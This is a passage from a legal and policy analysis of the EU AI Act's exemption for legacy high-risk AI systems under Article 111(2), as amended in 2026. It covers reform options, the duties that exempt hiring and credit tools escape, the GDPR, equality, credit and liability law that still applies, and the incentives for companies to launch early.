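The three institutions showed little interest in narrowing the exemption during the 2026 negotiations. Parliament's March position repeated the Commission's wording of Article 111(2), and the Council's position changed only a cross-reference. In June, the European Parliament replaced its March position with the resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), which corresponds to the final law.

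#### An end date for every legacy system

In its comments in the March working paper of the Council of the EU, Spain proposed that all legacy high-risk systems, even those that had not been significantly changed, comply by 2 August 2030, to match the deadline for public authorities. It argued that the exemption left these systems "devoid of effective regulatory oversight".

No other member state commented on Article 111(2) in that round. Spain described the change as highly desirable but not a red line. The synthetic content rule caused much more disagreement. At least five governments objected to giving existing generators six extra months to mark their output, and Poland called the issue its first priority. Parliament wanted three months, and the final law allows four.

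An end date would not be retroactive, and it would remove the problem in premise 3. It would also make borderline updates matter less, since a provider that wrongly decided a change was insignificant would still have to comply by 2030.

The main objection is the cost for systems that nobody can bring into compliance, such as a bank's old tool whose provider no longer exists. Some companies would also have to pay to assess a product they planned to retire a year later. Spain's date would have left only two years for AI in medical devices launched in July 2028.

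The medical device rules suggest a milder version, in which sales of old models stop at the end date but existing customers can keep using them. The bank could keep its old tool, but the provider could not sell the same model to new banks in 2032. This would keep the best reason for the exemption and remove the part that is hardest to defend. However, people assessed by the old tools would remain without the Act's protections until customers replaced those tools. Neither the institutions' negotiating positions nor the member states' comments on Article 111(2) included this option.

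#### A cut-off kept at August 2026

None of the three institutions proposed postponing the high-risk requirements while keeping the old cut-off, but an Austrian proposal would have had a similar effect for hiring tools. Austria wanted the requirements to start as planned and only the penalties to be delayed. Authorities could then have given companies guidance or requested corrections before they could fine anyone. The new cut-off depends on when the requirements start, so it would have stayed at 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems.

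Austria's plan was stricter than just keeping the old cut-off. A hiring tool launched in March 2027 would have had to meet the requirements immediately, even though the technical standards were unfinished. If only the old cut-off had been kept, its provider would have had until December 2027.

Germany preferred a fixed 12-month delay for both classes of system. For Annex III systems, that would have put the cut-off in August 2027, four months earlier than in the final law.

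The EU's data protection bodies also opposed a long delay. They warned in their joint opinion of January 2026 that it would leave more high-risk systems outside the requirements because of Article 111(2) (Inside Privacy, *European data protection authorities issue joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary). They also recalled their 2021 objection to exempting existing systems (Reed Smith, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*). In the press release on the opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original timeline for certain obligations and to keep any delay as short as possible.

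Keeping the old cut-off would have addressed the critics' complaint by preventing the delay from enlarging the exemption. But systems launched before August 2026 would still have been exempt with no end date, so this option does not affect premise 3.

It is also harder to adopt now than in early 2026, because companies that have launched systems since August may have relied on the amended rule.

#### Registration without the other duties

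Lawmakers could also require providers to register legacy systems in the EU database of high-risk systems without imposing the other duties. No institution proposed this in its position on Article 111(2), and no member state suggested it in comments on that provision.

The best argument for it comes from another part of the 2026 amendment. The Commission had proposed that providers no longer have to register systems that fall within an Annex III area but that they consider not to be high-risk. The EDPB and EDPS objected that this would encourage providers to claim undue exemptions to avoid public scrutiny. Lawmakers kept the registration duty and only reduced the information required.

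From December 2027, a provider must register a new hiring tool that performs only a narrow procedural task, even though the tool is not high-risk, but does not have to register a high-risk legacy tool that ranks every applicant.

Registration would cost little compared with a conformity assessment, and it would show authorities how many legacy systems exist. If providers also had to record the version on the market at the cut-off, authorities could later check whether the design had changed.

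But registering a biased tool does not make it fairer, and a provider that has gone out of business cannot register anything. Henning (2026) also reported, in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, that the Commission will not set up the database until the second half of 2027. A registration duty for legacy systems could start in 2028, but the database would come too late to provide an early count of companies rushing to launch before the cut-off.

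#### The Act's review clause

Article 112 requires the Commission to report on the Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, and to propose amendments where appropriate. The 2026 amendment left this clause unchanged, so the Commission can examine the exemption without a change in the law.

Waiting has some advantages. By 2029 the high-risk rules will have applied to hiring tools for well over a year, and the standards may be finished. The Commission could see whether many old systems were still being sold and choose an end date that providers could meet.

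However, the clause does not specifically require the Commission to study legacy systems, and the Commission will have little data on them if providers never have to register. Any end date would need a new law. The 2026 amendment took eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the original Act took more than three years. At those speeds, an end date proposed in August 2029 could become law between spring 2030 and late 2032, and companies would then need a transition period. By then, a credit-scoring tool launched in November 2027 could have been in use for five years or more without having to meet the high-risk requirements.

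## Oversight: what an exempt system escapes and which laws still bind it

The critics' fifth premise, that other laws do not provide equivalent oversight, is only partly correct. A legacy hiring or credit-scoring tool is still subject to data protection, equality and consumer law. Those laws give people some rights that the AI Act does not, including the right to compensation. Their main weakness is that they require few checks on a system before anyone uses it.

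### The duties that fall away

*EU AI Act compliance, one AI system at a time*, a guide by the compliance software company Modulos, lists eight main duties for the provider of a credit-scoring model, which also apply to the provider of a hiring tool. The table covers most of these duties and others under the Act, and shows the effect each would have had on a CV-ranking tool used by a private employer.

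| Duty | Who has it | Effect on a CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | Look for foreseeable harms, such as unfair rejection of older applicants, and keep reducing them |
| Data quality | Provider | Check whether the training data represent the people the tool will rank, and examine them for bias |
| Technical documentation | Provider | Record how the tool works and how the provider tested it |
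| Logging | Provider and employer | Keep automatic records of the tool's operation for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Provider and employer | Let trained recruiters understand and override the ranking |
| Accuracy and security | Provider | State how accurate the tool is and protect it against manipulation |
| Conformity assessment | Provider | Check all of the above before the first sale |
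| Registration | Provider | List the tool in a public EU database |
| Incident reporting | Provider | Report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights, normally within 15 days |
| Information | Employer | Tell applicants and staff that the employer uses the tool |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit or insurance tools | None, because an ordinary private employer does not have this duty |
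| Explanation (Article 86) | Employer | Explain the tool's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision |

Under the Act, providers of hiring tools assess their own products, so the exemption removes no independent inspection. It does remove the obligations to do the tests, keep the evidence and take legal responsibility for the result, which are enforced by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

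Credit scoring loses more oversight, because the exemption also removes the fundamental rights assessment. That assessment requires a bank to describe which groups the tool could harm, how staff will supervise it and what the bank will do if something goes wrong.

### What still applies within the AI Act

Article 111(2) preserves the bans in Article 5, so they still apply to old systems. For example, a legacy hiring tool may not infer applicants' emotions from their faces during video interviews. The 2026 amendment added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and these have also applied to old systems since 2 December 2026.

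It is much less clear whether the rest of the Act applies to legacy systems. Article 111(2) says that "this Regulation shall apply" to their operators "only if" the design changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts operators of unchanged systems from every provision except Article 5. A narrower reading exempts them only from the special rules for high-risk systems.

Lawyers have described the exemption as covering either the whole AI Act or only its high-risk rules. In a 2024 guide, the law firm Taylor Wessing wrote that the Act will apply to existing systems only if they undergo significant design changes. White & Case's *EU AI Act enforcement timeline* (2024) refers to "no enforcement of the rules on high-risk AI systems", and SRD Rechtsanwälte similarly describe an exemption from the high-risk requirements. These are all short summaries for clients, so they are weak evidence on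 this point.

The best argument for the literal reading is that lawmakers named only one exception, Article 5, and could have listed others if they had wanted more of the Act to apply. Recital 39 of the amendment also allows further sales "without any additional obligations".

#### Transparency

The literal reading has strange results for Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50 sets four transparency duties, covering chatbots, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes and certain published texts. These duties apply to any AI system used in these ways, high-risk or not, according to McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* (2026).

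Suppose a company launches a chatbot in March 2027 that interviews job applicants and scores their answers. On the literal reading, its high-risk status would exempt it from having to make clear that it is not a person, a requirement that applies even to a restaurant's booking chatbot.

The result is even odder for emotion recognition systems, which the Act treats as high-risk where it does not ban them. Article 50 requires companies that use these systems to tell the people exposed to them. The Commission's guidelines confirm that they must do so by the first exposure at the latest, according to a summary by the law firm William Fry, *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). If the literal reading were right, this duty would have almost no lasting effect on any such system launched before December 2027.

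The amendment gives the narrower reading more support. It sets a new deadline for older generators of synthetic content to mark their output, with no exception for high-risk systems. William Fry adds that an older system that both chats and generates content gets extra time only for the marking duty. The firm's *Part 1* (2026), on the draft guidelines, also says that Article 50 applies regardless of when a system first came onto the market, but it does not discuss the conflict with Article 111(2).

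The narrower reading is therefore more convincing for Article 50, although a court would have to read "this Regulation" as meaning only part of it. A company that hid the fact that its chatbot is an AI would be taking a considerable legal risk, though it could argue that "this Regulation" means the whole Regulation.

#### AI literacy and bias checks

Since the amendment, Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, has required providers and deployers to "take measures to support" their staff's knowledge of AI, but does not require them to guarantee any particular level. The usual reasons for exempting old products do not fit this duty, because it concerns a company's staff rather than the design of a product. Most employers also have the duty because of other AI systems they use.

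The literal reading could also harm companies, because the Act contains permissions as well as duties. Checking whether a hiring tool disadvantages disabled people or ethnic minorities may require health or ethnicity data, which the GDPR restricts. The new Article 4a allows companies to process such data for bias checks if they have no adequate alternative and follow strict safeguards. If the Act does not apply to legacy providers, they cannot use this permission, and the exemption would perversely make voluntary bias checks harder.

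#### Powers over dangerous systems

National authorities have had enforcement powers under the Act since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026). Article 79 lets them order a company to correct or withdraw a risky system that violates the Act. Article 82 lets them act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 82 would suit legacy systems well, because they violate no high-risk requirement but may still be dangerous. On the literal reading, authorities could not use Article 82 against them and would have to rely on other laws. The narrower reading again makes more sense. Lawmakers wanted to give companies legal certainty and avoid disruption, but neither aim justifies leaving a system in use after an authority has found it dangerous.

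#### The right to an explanation

Article 86 probably does not apply to exempt systems, even under the narrower reading of the exemption. Although it is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, it covers only decisions based on those systems.

The exemption leaves an applicant's right to an explanation under the Act without effect, because it removes the employer's duty to provide one. She could also argue that her own right survives because Article 111(2) restricts the Act only for operators, and the Act's scope article, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its amended form, lists "affected persons" separately from companies. But her right depends on the employer's duty, and the employer is an operator.

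### Other laws and their start dates

Other laws still apply to a system that is exempt from the AI Act. Article 2(7) of the amended Act leaves the GDPR unaffected except for a few rules such as Article 4a. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) maps common AI tools to the laws that govern them. A tool that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails falls under both the AI Act's high-risk rules and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

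Some of the laws apply according to the age of the system, and others according to what a company does with it today. For directives, which member states must turn into national law, the table gives the date from which the national rules should apply.

| Law | Start | Does it reach older AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Equality directives | 2000s | Yes, they cover each new decision |
| GDPR | May 2018 | Yes, it covers each use of personal data |
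| Medical Device Regulation | May 2021 | Yes, with transition rules for older devices |
| General Product Safety Regulation | December 2024 | Mainly products sold since then |
| Consumer Credit Directive | 20 November 2026 | Yes, if the loan is new |
| Platform Work Directive | 2 December 2026 | Yes, if a platform still uses the system |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | No, only products marketed or put into service after that date |

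#### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

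The word "solely" could make this right easy to avoid, because a company could have an employee approve every automated recommendation. The European Court of Justice made that harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank refused her a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have avoided Article 22, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

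In February 2025 the Court clarified what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her creditworthiness. The Court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the assessment used and how, in terms she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

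These judgments also apply to legacy systems, and they give people much of what Article 86 would have given them. But Article 86 covers any significant decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person carefully considered that output. The GDPR's right to an explanation is certain to apply only if the automated result was largely decisive.

Article 22 of the GDPR may also become weaker. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording it so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

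The GDPR also requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it starts processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk. Such processing includes systematic evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, so an employer that uses a ranking tool will usually need an assessment. The AI Act's amended Article 27 lets deployers reuse parts of it in their fundamental rights assessment.

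#### Equality law and platform work

EU equality law prohibits discrimination in hiring on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. It also covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. For example, a tool that penalises gaps in a CV could disadvantage women who have taken parental leave. The employer is responsible even if it did not intend to discriminate and bought the tool from someone else.

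The main difficulty for claimants is proving discrimination. A claimant first has to establish facts that suggest it, and the employer must then show that there was none. In the 2012 *Meister* case, a German company twice rejected a software developer of Russian origin without an interview or reasons. The European Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a court could count the company's refusal to give her any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

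EU equality law has larger gaps outside employment. For instance, its directives do not prohibit disability discrimination by private health insurers, although many national laws do.

The Platform Work Directive goes further than general employment law, but it covers only digital labour platforms such as food delivery apps, so it does not help applicants for ordinary office jobs. Platforms must tell workers and applicants about their automated systems, may not process data on their emotional state, and must regularly review the systems' effects with human involvement. Workers can also ask for an explanation and a human review of important decisions. These rules apply even if a courier platform uses an exempt tool from 2027.

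#### Consumer credit

A rejected borrower is better protected than a rejected job applicant. The new Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers the right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if the processing does not determine the result. The lender must explain the assessment, including its logic and risks, and the consumer can ask for a review of the decision.

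These rights depend on the date of the loan agreement, not the date of the software. If a bank rejects an application in 2032 using a credit-scoring tool that dates from November 2027, the applicant still has them. The directive does not cover mortgages, and it does not require developers to test their tools for bias.

#### Product safety and liability

Premise 5 is weakest for AI in regulated products. A legacy medical device still needs an outside assessment under medical device law, and its manufacturer must evaluate clinical evidence, monitor the device after sale and report serious incidents. The exemption mainly removes the AI Act's additional rules on matters such as biased training data.

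Caroli's example of a chatbot in a doll is too pessimistic for similar reasons. The General Product Safety Regulation fills gaps in product-specific law, and it requires companies to consider a product's learning and predictive functions when they assess its safety. She is right that the regulation is much less specific than the AI Act.

The new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and makes manufacturers liable for defects that cause death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. It will apply to most of the Annex III systems that the delay exempts, because the window for launching them runs until December 2027. But it does not cover discrimination or the loss of a job opportunity.

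The legacy exemption also makes some liability claims harder. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm they suffered. A patient injured by a newer medical device could point to a violation of the AI Act, while one injured by a legacy device would have to rely on medical device law or prove the defect in another way.

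### A hiring tool from 2027 rejects an applicant in 2029

Caroli's hiring example shows how these laws work together. Suppose a company launches a CV-ranking tool for private employers in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design. In 2029 an employer uses it to rank 500 applications. A recruiter opens the top 20, and a 57-year-old applicant ranked 340th receives a standard rejection email.

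She can ask the employer for a copy of her personal data, which includes any score the tool gave her. The GDPR normally gives the employer one month to respond. She does not have to prove that anything went wrong.

Her right to an explanation depends on how the employer used the ranking. Nobody opened her application, so the tool effectively made the decision. The reasoning in SCHUFA therefore applies, even though that case concerned an outside credit agency. She should be able to demand an explanation and ask a person to reconsider her application.

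If the recruiter had read all 500 applications and used the ranking as one factor among several, the GDPR would still give her the data, but probably not an explanation of the ranking or a right to human review. Article 86 would have required an explanation even then, because the employer would still have based its decision partly on the tool's output.

If she suspects age discrimination, she can sue the employer under national equality law. But her own score is little evidence of how the tool treats older people in general, and she has no right to the other applicants' data. She could ask the national equality body for help, and under a 2024 directive such bodies should be able to investigate suspected discrimination. Even then, the most useful evidence may not exist, because nobody had to test the tool for age bias.

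She is unlikely to succeed in a claim against the software company. The company usually processes applicants' data on the employer's behalf, so the employer has to answer her GDPR requests. The company can owe her compensation if it violated its own GDPR duties, but selling a biased tool does not automatically violate them. The AI Act would not have given her a right to compensation from the company either.

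The table compares her position with that of an applicant rejected by a tool launched in January 2028. The second applicant has the rights in both columns.

| What she wants | Under other law | Added by the AI Act for the newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| To learn that the employer used AI | Employer must tell her if the tool effectively decided | Employer must tell her even if the tool only assisted |
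| Her data and score | Yes, from the employer (GDPR) | Nothing |
| An explanation | From the employer, if the ranking was largely decisive (GDPR) | From the employer, even if a recruiter made the final decision |
| A human review | From the employer, if the ranking was largely decisive (GDPR) | No personal right, but trained staff must oversee the tool |
| Evidence of bias | She must first establish suspicious facts (equality law) | Authorities can demand the provider's tests and documentation |
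| Compensation | From the employer, for discrimination or a GDPR violation that harmed her | Nothing |
| An authority to complain to | Data protection authority or equality body | The authority that enforces the AI Act |

Caroli's claim in Soares's article is only about the AI Act, so it is compatible with everything in the middle column. The column shows that the employer remains accountable for how it uses the tool. The software company that built the tool has far fewer obligations.

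### Checks before harm occurs

The GDPR's impact assessment is the main check still required before an employer uses a legacy hiring tool. The employer has to carry it out, but may know almost nothing about how the software company trained its model. If the company processes data on the employer's behalf, the GDPR requires it to help, but only with the information available to it, so a company that never tested its tool for bias has no results to share.

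Regulators rarely see these assessments, because an employer has to consult the data protection authority only if it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. No public register shows which tools employers use. Under the AI Act, the provider would have tested the product once for all its customers, whereas many employers using a legacy tool may each write their own assessment based on the same sales material.

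Employers have a reason to demand more because they are liable for discrimination. A large company may refuse to buy a tool without independent bias tests, but a small one has less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for.

The missing records also weaken the laws that apply afterwards. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain documentation that companies created or kept "pursuant to this Regulation". A legacy provider may have no such documents. The bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly, but they cannot obtain logs that nobody kept. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

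Most importantly, other laws often depend on someone noticing a problem. Suppose a legacy tool shortlists 10% of younger applicants and only 7% of equally qualified older ones. Among 1,000 older applicants, about 30 miss an interview they would otherwise have had. A test before launch could reveal the difference, but each of the 30 sees only their own rejection email, much like those sent to hundreds of younger applicants.

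## The incentive to launch early, and how many systems it could affect

The critics' fourth premise is partly a prediction that many companies will launch high-risk systems before the cut-off and then leave them unchanged. An early launch makes financial sense for a small company that would otherwise have to build its compliance procedures from scratch, but an established company may save only a few thousand euros per product. No one has counted the systems that could benefit, so estimates of their number are rough.

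### Two separate incentives

Lagodinsky and Vranken both expected the delay to encourage a rush to market, though Vranken was cautious, telling Soares that "some companies might abuse this timeline". The lawyers Van Eecke and Eastwood went further in December 2025, writing that the exemption would encourage accelerated launches "for most businesses". They advise companies and have no obvious reason to exaggerate a loophole, but they gave no figures. They were writing about the Commission's proposal, and the fixed dates in the final law make an early launch easier to plan.

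The incentive to launch before the cut-off is separate from the incentive to leave the design unchanged afterwards. For example, a company that launched on its normal schedule might find that its tool is exempt and only then start to hold back improvements. SRD Rechtsanwälte already advise companies to control changes carefully after the cut-off.

### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the proposed Act and its supporting study, which the Brussels think tank CEPS carried out with two consultancies. CEPS explained its figures in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

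| Cost | Estimate | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 per system | Provider |
| Outside review of the documentation | €3,000–7,500 per system | Providers that need an outside assessment |
| New quality management system | €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year | Providers that do not have one |
| Human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year | Deployer |

The Commission assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. It estimated that the work on data, documentation and information for users would cost a little over €10,000, then cut this by about a third because companies would do some of the work anyway. This leaves about 4% of the development cost. A company that did not already test its systems for accuracy and robustness would pay about €10,700 more.

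The quality management system, the set of internal procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products, matters much more. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the total cost for a small business at up to €400,000. CEPS objected that a company pays the full price only if it has no such system, and that later products cost less once the system exists. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff defended leaving the cost out of the impact assessment by arguing that most companies that make AI already had a quality management system.

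The Commission's assumption is reasonable for medical device makers, since product law already requires them to have a quality management system, but it is doubtful for a startup that sells hiring software. The impact assessment put the average annual value added of a small or medium-sized company at €174,000, which is less than the lowest estimate of what a new quality management system costs. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have let more small companies use a simplified version, which should cost less.

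Industry estimates are higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that put the cost at €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification. The association represents companies that would have to pay this cost. Providers of hiring and credit-scoring tools do not need an outside certificate under the Act.

### When the exemption pays

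Suppose a company could spend an extra €30,000 to launch a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 instead of spring 2028. The tool then stays on sale, unchanged, for five years. The table compares an established company that has a quality management system with a startup that does not. The compliance costs are the 2021 estimates, using the lowest figure for a new quality management system. The cost of launching early and the profit lost by not updating the tool are invented for illustration.

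| Company and product | Compliance cost avoided | Cost of launching early | Profit lost without updates | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company, slow-ageing tool | €7,000 | €30,000 | €0 | −€23,000 |
| Startup, slow-ageing tool | €557,000 | €30,000 | €100,000 | +€427,000 |
| Startup, fast-ageing tool | €557,000 | €30,000 | €750,000 | −€223,000 |

The established company has no reason to hurry. If its tool was going to be ready in November anyway, it saves €7,000 at no cost, but that is too little to justify holding back useful improvements for years. The startup gains overall as long as an outdated design reduces its profit by less than about €105,000 a year.

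The startup does not have to decide in 2027 how long to keep the design. If it redesigns the tool after two years, it has to pay for the quality management system then, but it will have avoided two years of maintenance costs, or €142,800. Subtracting the €30,000 spent on launching early leaves it about €113,000 better off. Companies might therefore rush to market even if few intend to freeze their designs, so a rush would not by itself prove Vranken's forecast that a large share of these systems will never have to comply.

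The startup would save less if it planned to launch a second high-risk product in 2028, because it would need a quality management system for that product anyway. Exempting the first tool would then save little more than the €7,000. The exemption is worth most to companies with a single high-risk product.

These figures leave out the risk of fines and the uncertainty caused by the late standards, both of which make the exemption more valuable. They also leave out the customers' savings. In the earlier example of a credit-scoring tool sold to forty-one banks, the Commission's estimate for human oversight implies that the exemption would save the banks a combined €205,000 to €328,000 a year, if they would not otherwise have done this work. The provider might therefore be able to charge more for an exempt tool.

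The cost estimates only partly support Lagodinsky's view that the incentive is strongest for the riskiest systems. Biometric systems and regulated products can need an outside assessment, but the quality management system affects the total much more, and its cost depends on the company. The European Commission also expected providers of high-risk systems to take more precautions than average even without the Act, which would reduce the extra cost. The incentive is therefore strongest for providers that would otherwise do very little, which is arguably worse than what Lagodinsky feared. CEPS estimated the cost for a company that met none of the requirements at 17% of development spending, or about €29,000 for the Commission's average system.

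### What could hold companies back

Customers may prefer a tool that has passed a conformity assessment. The Commission predicted that businesses would value assurance that a product does not expose them to legal risk. This argument is weaker for exempt systems, because an employer that uses one is also exempt from the deployer's duties. But the employer can still be liable for discrimination, and it could acquire duties under the Act if an update ended the exemption. A large bank with a cautious legal department might well insist on a compliant product, while a small employer is more likely to focus on price.

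Providers that sell to public buyers have a stronger reason to comply, because they face an August 2030 deadline. Public buyers could also use their contracts to require compliance sooner. A company that sells to both city governments and private employers therefore usually gains little from the exemption.

Liability puts more pressure on makers of medical devices than on makers of hiring tools, because the new product liability rules do not cover a lost job opportunity.

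The exemption may also be short-lived for a tool that depends on another company's language model, because models age quickly and the tool may have to change within a few years. However, this may affect only a minority of high-risk systems. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German AI startups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, found that 12% of the 111 generative AI startups were high-risk. They made up about 13 of the 142 high-risk startups in the sample. Some of the others may also rely on hosted language models, but many probably use their own.

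### Old power plants and old medical devices

American law has exempted existing facilities and products before, and some of those exemptions lasted for decades.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments required new power plants to meet strict national emission standards. Existing plants were exempt from these standards unless their owners modified them in a way that increased pollution, although state rules still applied. Routine maintenance did not count as a modification.

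The economist Robert Stavins, in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), argued that rules of this kind slow the replacement of old equipment. Because a new plant has to comply and an old one is exempt, the rule makes it cheaper to keep the old plant running relative to replacing it. If replacement is delayed long enough, pollution can be higher than with no rule at all. The legal scholars Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz identified the same incentive in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007).

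The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2012 that generating units from 1978 or earlier still produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010, but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. The exemption does not explain the whole difference, because older plants would have been dirtier anyway.

The definition of a modification caused lasting disputes. In 1999 the US government sued seven electricity companies, alleging that they had treated major upgrades as routine maintenance. A provider of a legacy hiring tool has a similar reason to describe a redesign as a routine update.

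The comparison with software is weak in other ways. A power plant can run for fifty years, and the equipment to clean its emissions can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Few hiring tools will last ten years without a redesign, and compliance costs far less. The incentive to leave a design unchanged should therefore be weaker for most AI systems. But a provider can sell unlimited copies of an exempt AI model, whereas the number of customers an exempt power plant can serve is limited by its capacity.

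Medical devices are closer to software in this respect. When Congress introduced safety reviews for devices in 1976, it let devices already on the market stay. Makers of the riskiest types would need approval only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had issued a separate rule for each type. Until then, companies could also sell new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to the old ones without the full approval process.

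The FDA was slow to issue these rules. In 1990 Congress told it to review the remaining types. The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that between 2003 and 2007 the FDA had still cleared 228 applications for devices in the highest risk class through the easier route. The FDA did not require full approval for metal-on-metal hip replacements until 2016, forty years after the original law. By then, several of these implants had failed in large numbers of patients.

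The European exemption is narrower than the American one because it covers only the same type and model. A competitor cannot avoid the AI Act by showing that its new hiring tool resembles one from 2027. But the American rules let the FDA end the exemption for one type of device at a time, and Article 111(2) gives the Commission no such power over private-sector AI systems.

Both American cases show that an exemption for existing products can last much longer than lawmakers expect. They do not show that companies will rush to launch before the cut-off.

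### What share of AI systems is high-risk

The European Commission estimated in 2021 that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. This was an assumption not based on a survey, and the Commission made it before lawmakers had settled the list of high-risk uses.

An early survey by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, suggested a higher share. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classified 18% of 106 systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. The other 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The sample came mainly from industry, according to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*. The survey also predates the exception for systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, and that exception lowers the high-risk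 share.

For its larger 2026 study, the institute used a language model and human reviewers to classify 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German startups. Of the 559 startups it could classify, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use. The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German AI startups.

That conclusion goes too far, because the Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute counted each startup by its riskiest use. The startups averaged about four uses each. If each high-risk startup had only one high-risk use, about 6% or 7% of all uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be about 25%. Startups are also not typical of all AI providers. High-risk startups in the study were especially common in health and social work, transport and human resources,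 which suggests that the exemption will matter most in those fields.

### How many systems and employers

The Commission's figures allow a very rough estimate of the number of systems. It expected €30 billion to €65 billion of AI investment in the EU in 2025. At €170,000 per system, that would pay for about 176,000 to 382,000 systems. If 5% to 15% were high-risk, companies would develop about 9,000 to 57,000 high-risk systems a year, or 12,000 to 76,000 over the sixteen months the delay adds for Annex III systems.

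These numbers are probably too high. Much AI investment goes into computers, data centres and general-purpose models, and some projects never reach the market. The average development cost was also an assumption.

Data on AI use are better than data on launches. In 2025, 20.0% of EU businesses used AI, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which uses figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The share was above 60% in information and communication but generally below 12% in construction, transport and hospitality.

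Figures on hiring are older. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that 8% of businesses using AI in 2021 used it for human resources or recruiting. That was roughly 9,000 of the 1.5 million businesses with at least ten workers that the survey represented. If that share had stayed the same while overall AI use grew to 20%, the number in 2025 would have been about 24,000. The real number could be much higher, because language models have made it easier to screen CVs since 2021. But not all of these uses are high-risk.

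A newer survey covers other kinds of workplace software. In October 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reported that 42% of the small and medium-sized companies surveyed used AI or "algorithmic management", a category that includes some software without AI. Of these companies, 36% used it to monitor performance and productivity, which would be about 15% of all the companies surveyed. AI that monitors and evaluates individual workers is on the high-risk list, so the exemption could affect many existing workers as well as job applicants. However, most of the companies using these tools described their use as limited and experimental.

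In 2021, 53% of the businesses that used AI had bought ready-made software, so thousands of employers may share a few popular products. The number of systems may therefore be much smaller than the number of employers. One exempt hiring tool with a large market share could affect more applicants than a hundred small ones.

### How large a share could stay exempt

A simple model shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose companies launch 100 Annex III systems a month during the sixteen-month delay and in the five years after the cut-off. By December 2032 they would have launched 7,600 systems, 1,600 of them during the delay. If companies rush, they bring forward another 1,600 launches, so 3,200 systems launch before the cut-off. The table shows the share of all 7,600 systems that would still be exempt at the end of 2032.

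| | One in five early systems stays unchanged | Four in five stay unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| No rush | 4% | 17% |
| Launches double before the cut-off | 8% | 34% |

All the inputs are illustrative, though the percentages would be the same at any steady rate of launches. The model excludes systems launched before August 2026 and assumes that no product leaves the market.

Doubling the number of early launches doubles the exempt share, but how many systems stay unchanged can matter more. If most designs last, a sixth of the systems could be exempt in 2032 even without a rush to launch early. If most designs change within five years, less than a tenth would be exempt even after a large rush. Critics have concentrated on the rush, but their forecast depends at least as much on whether companies change their systems after launch.

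### Whether a rush has begun

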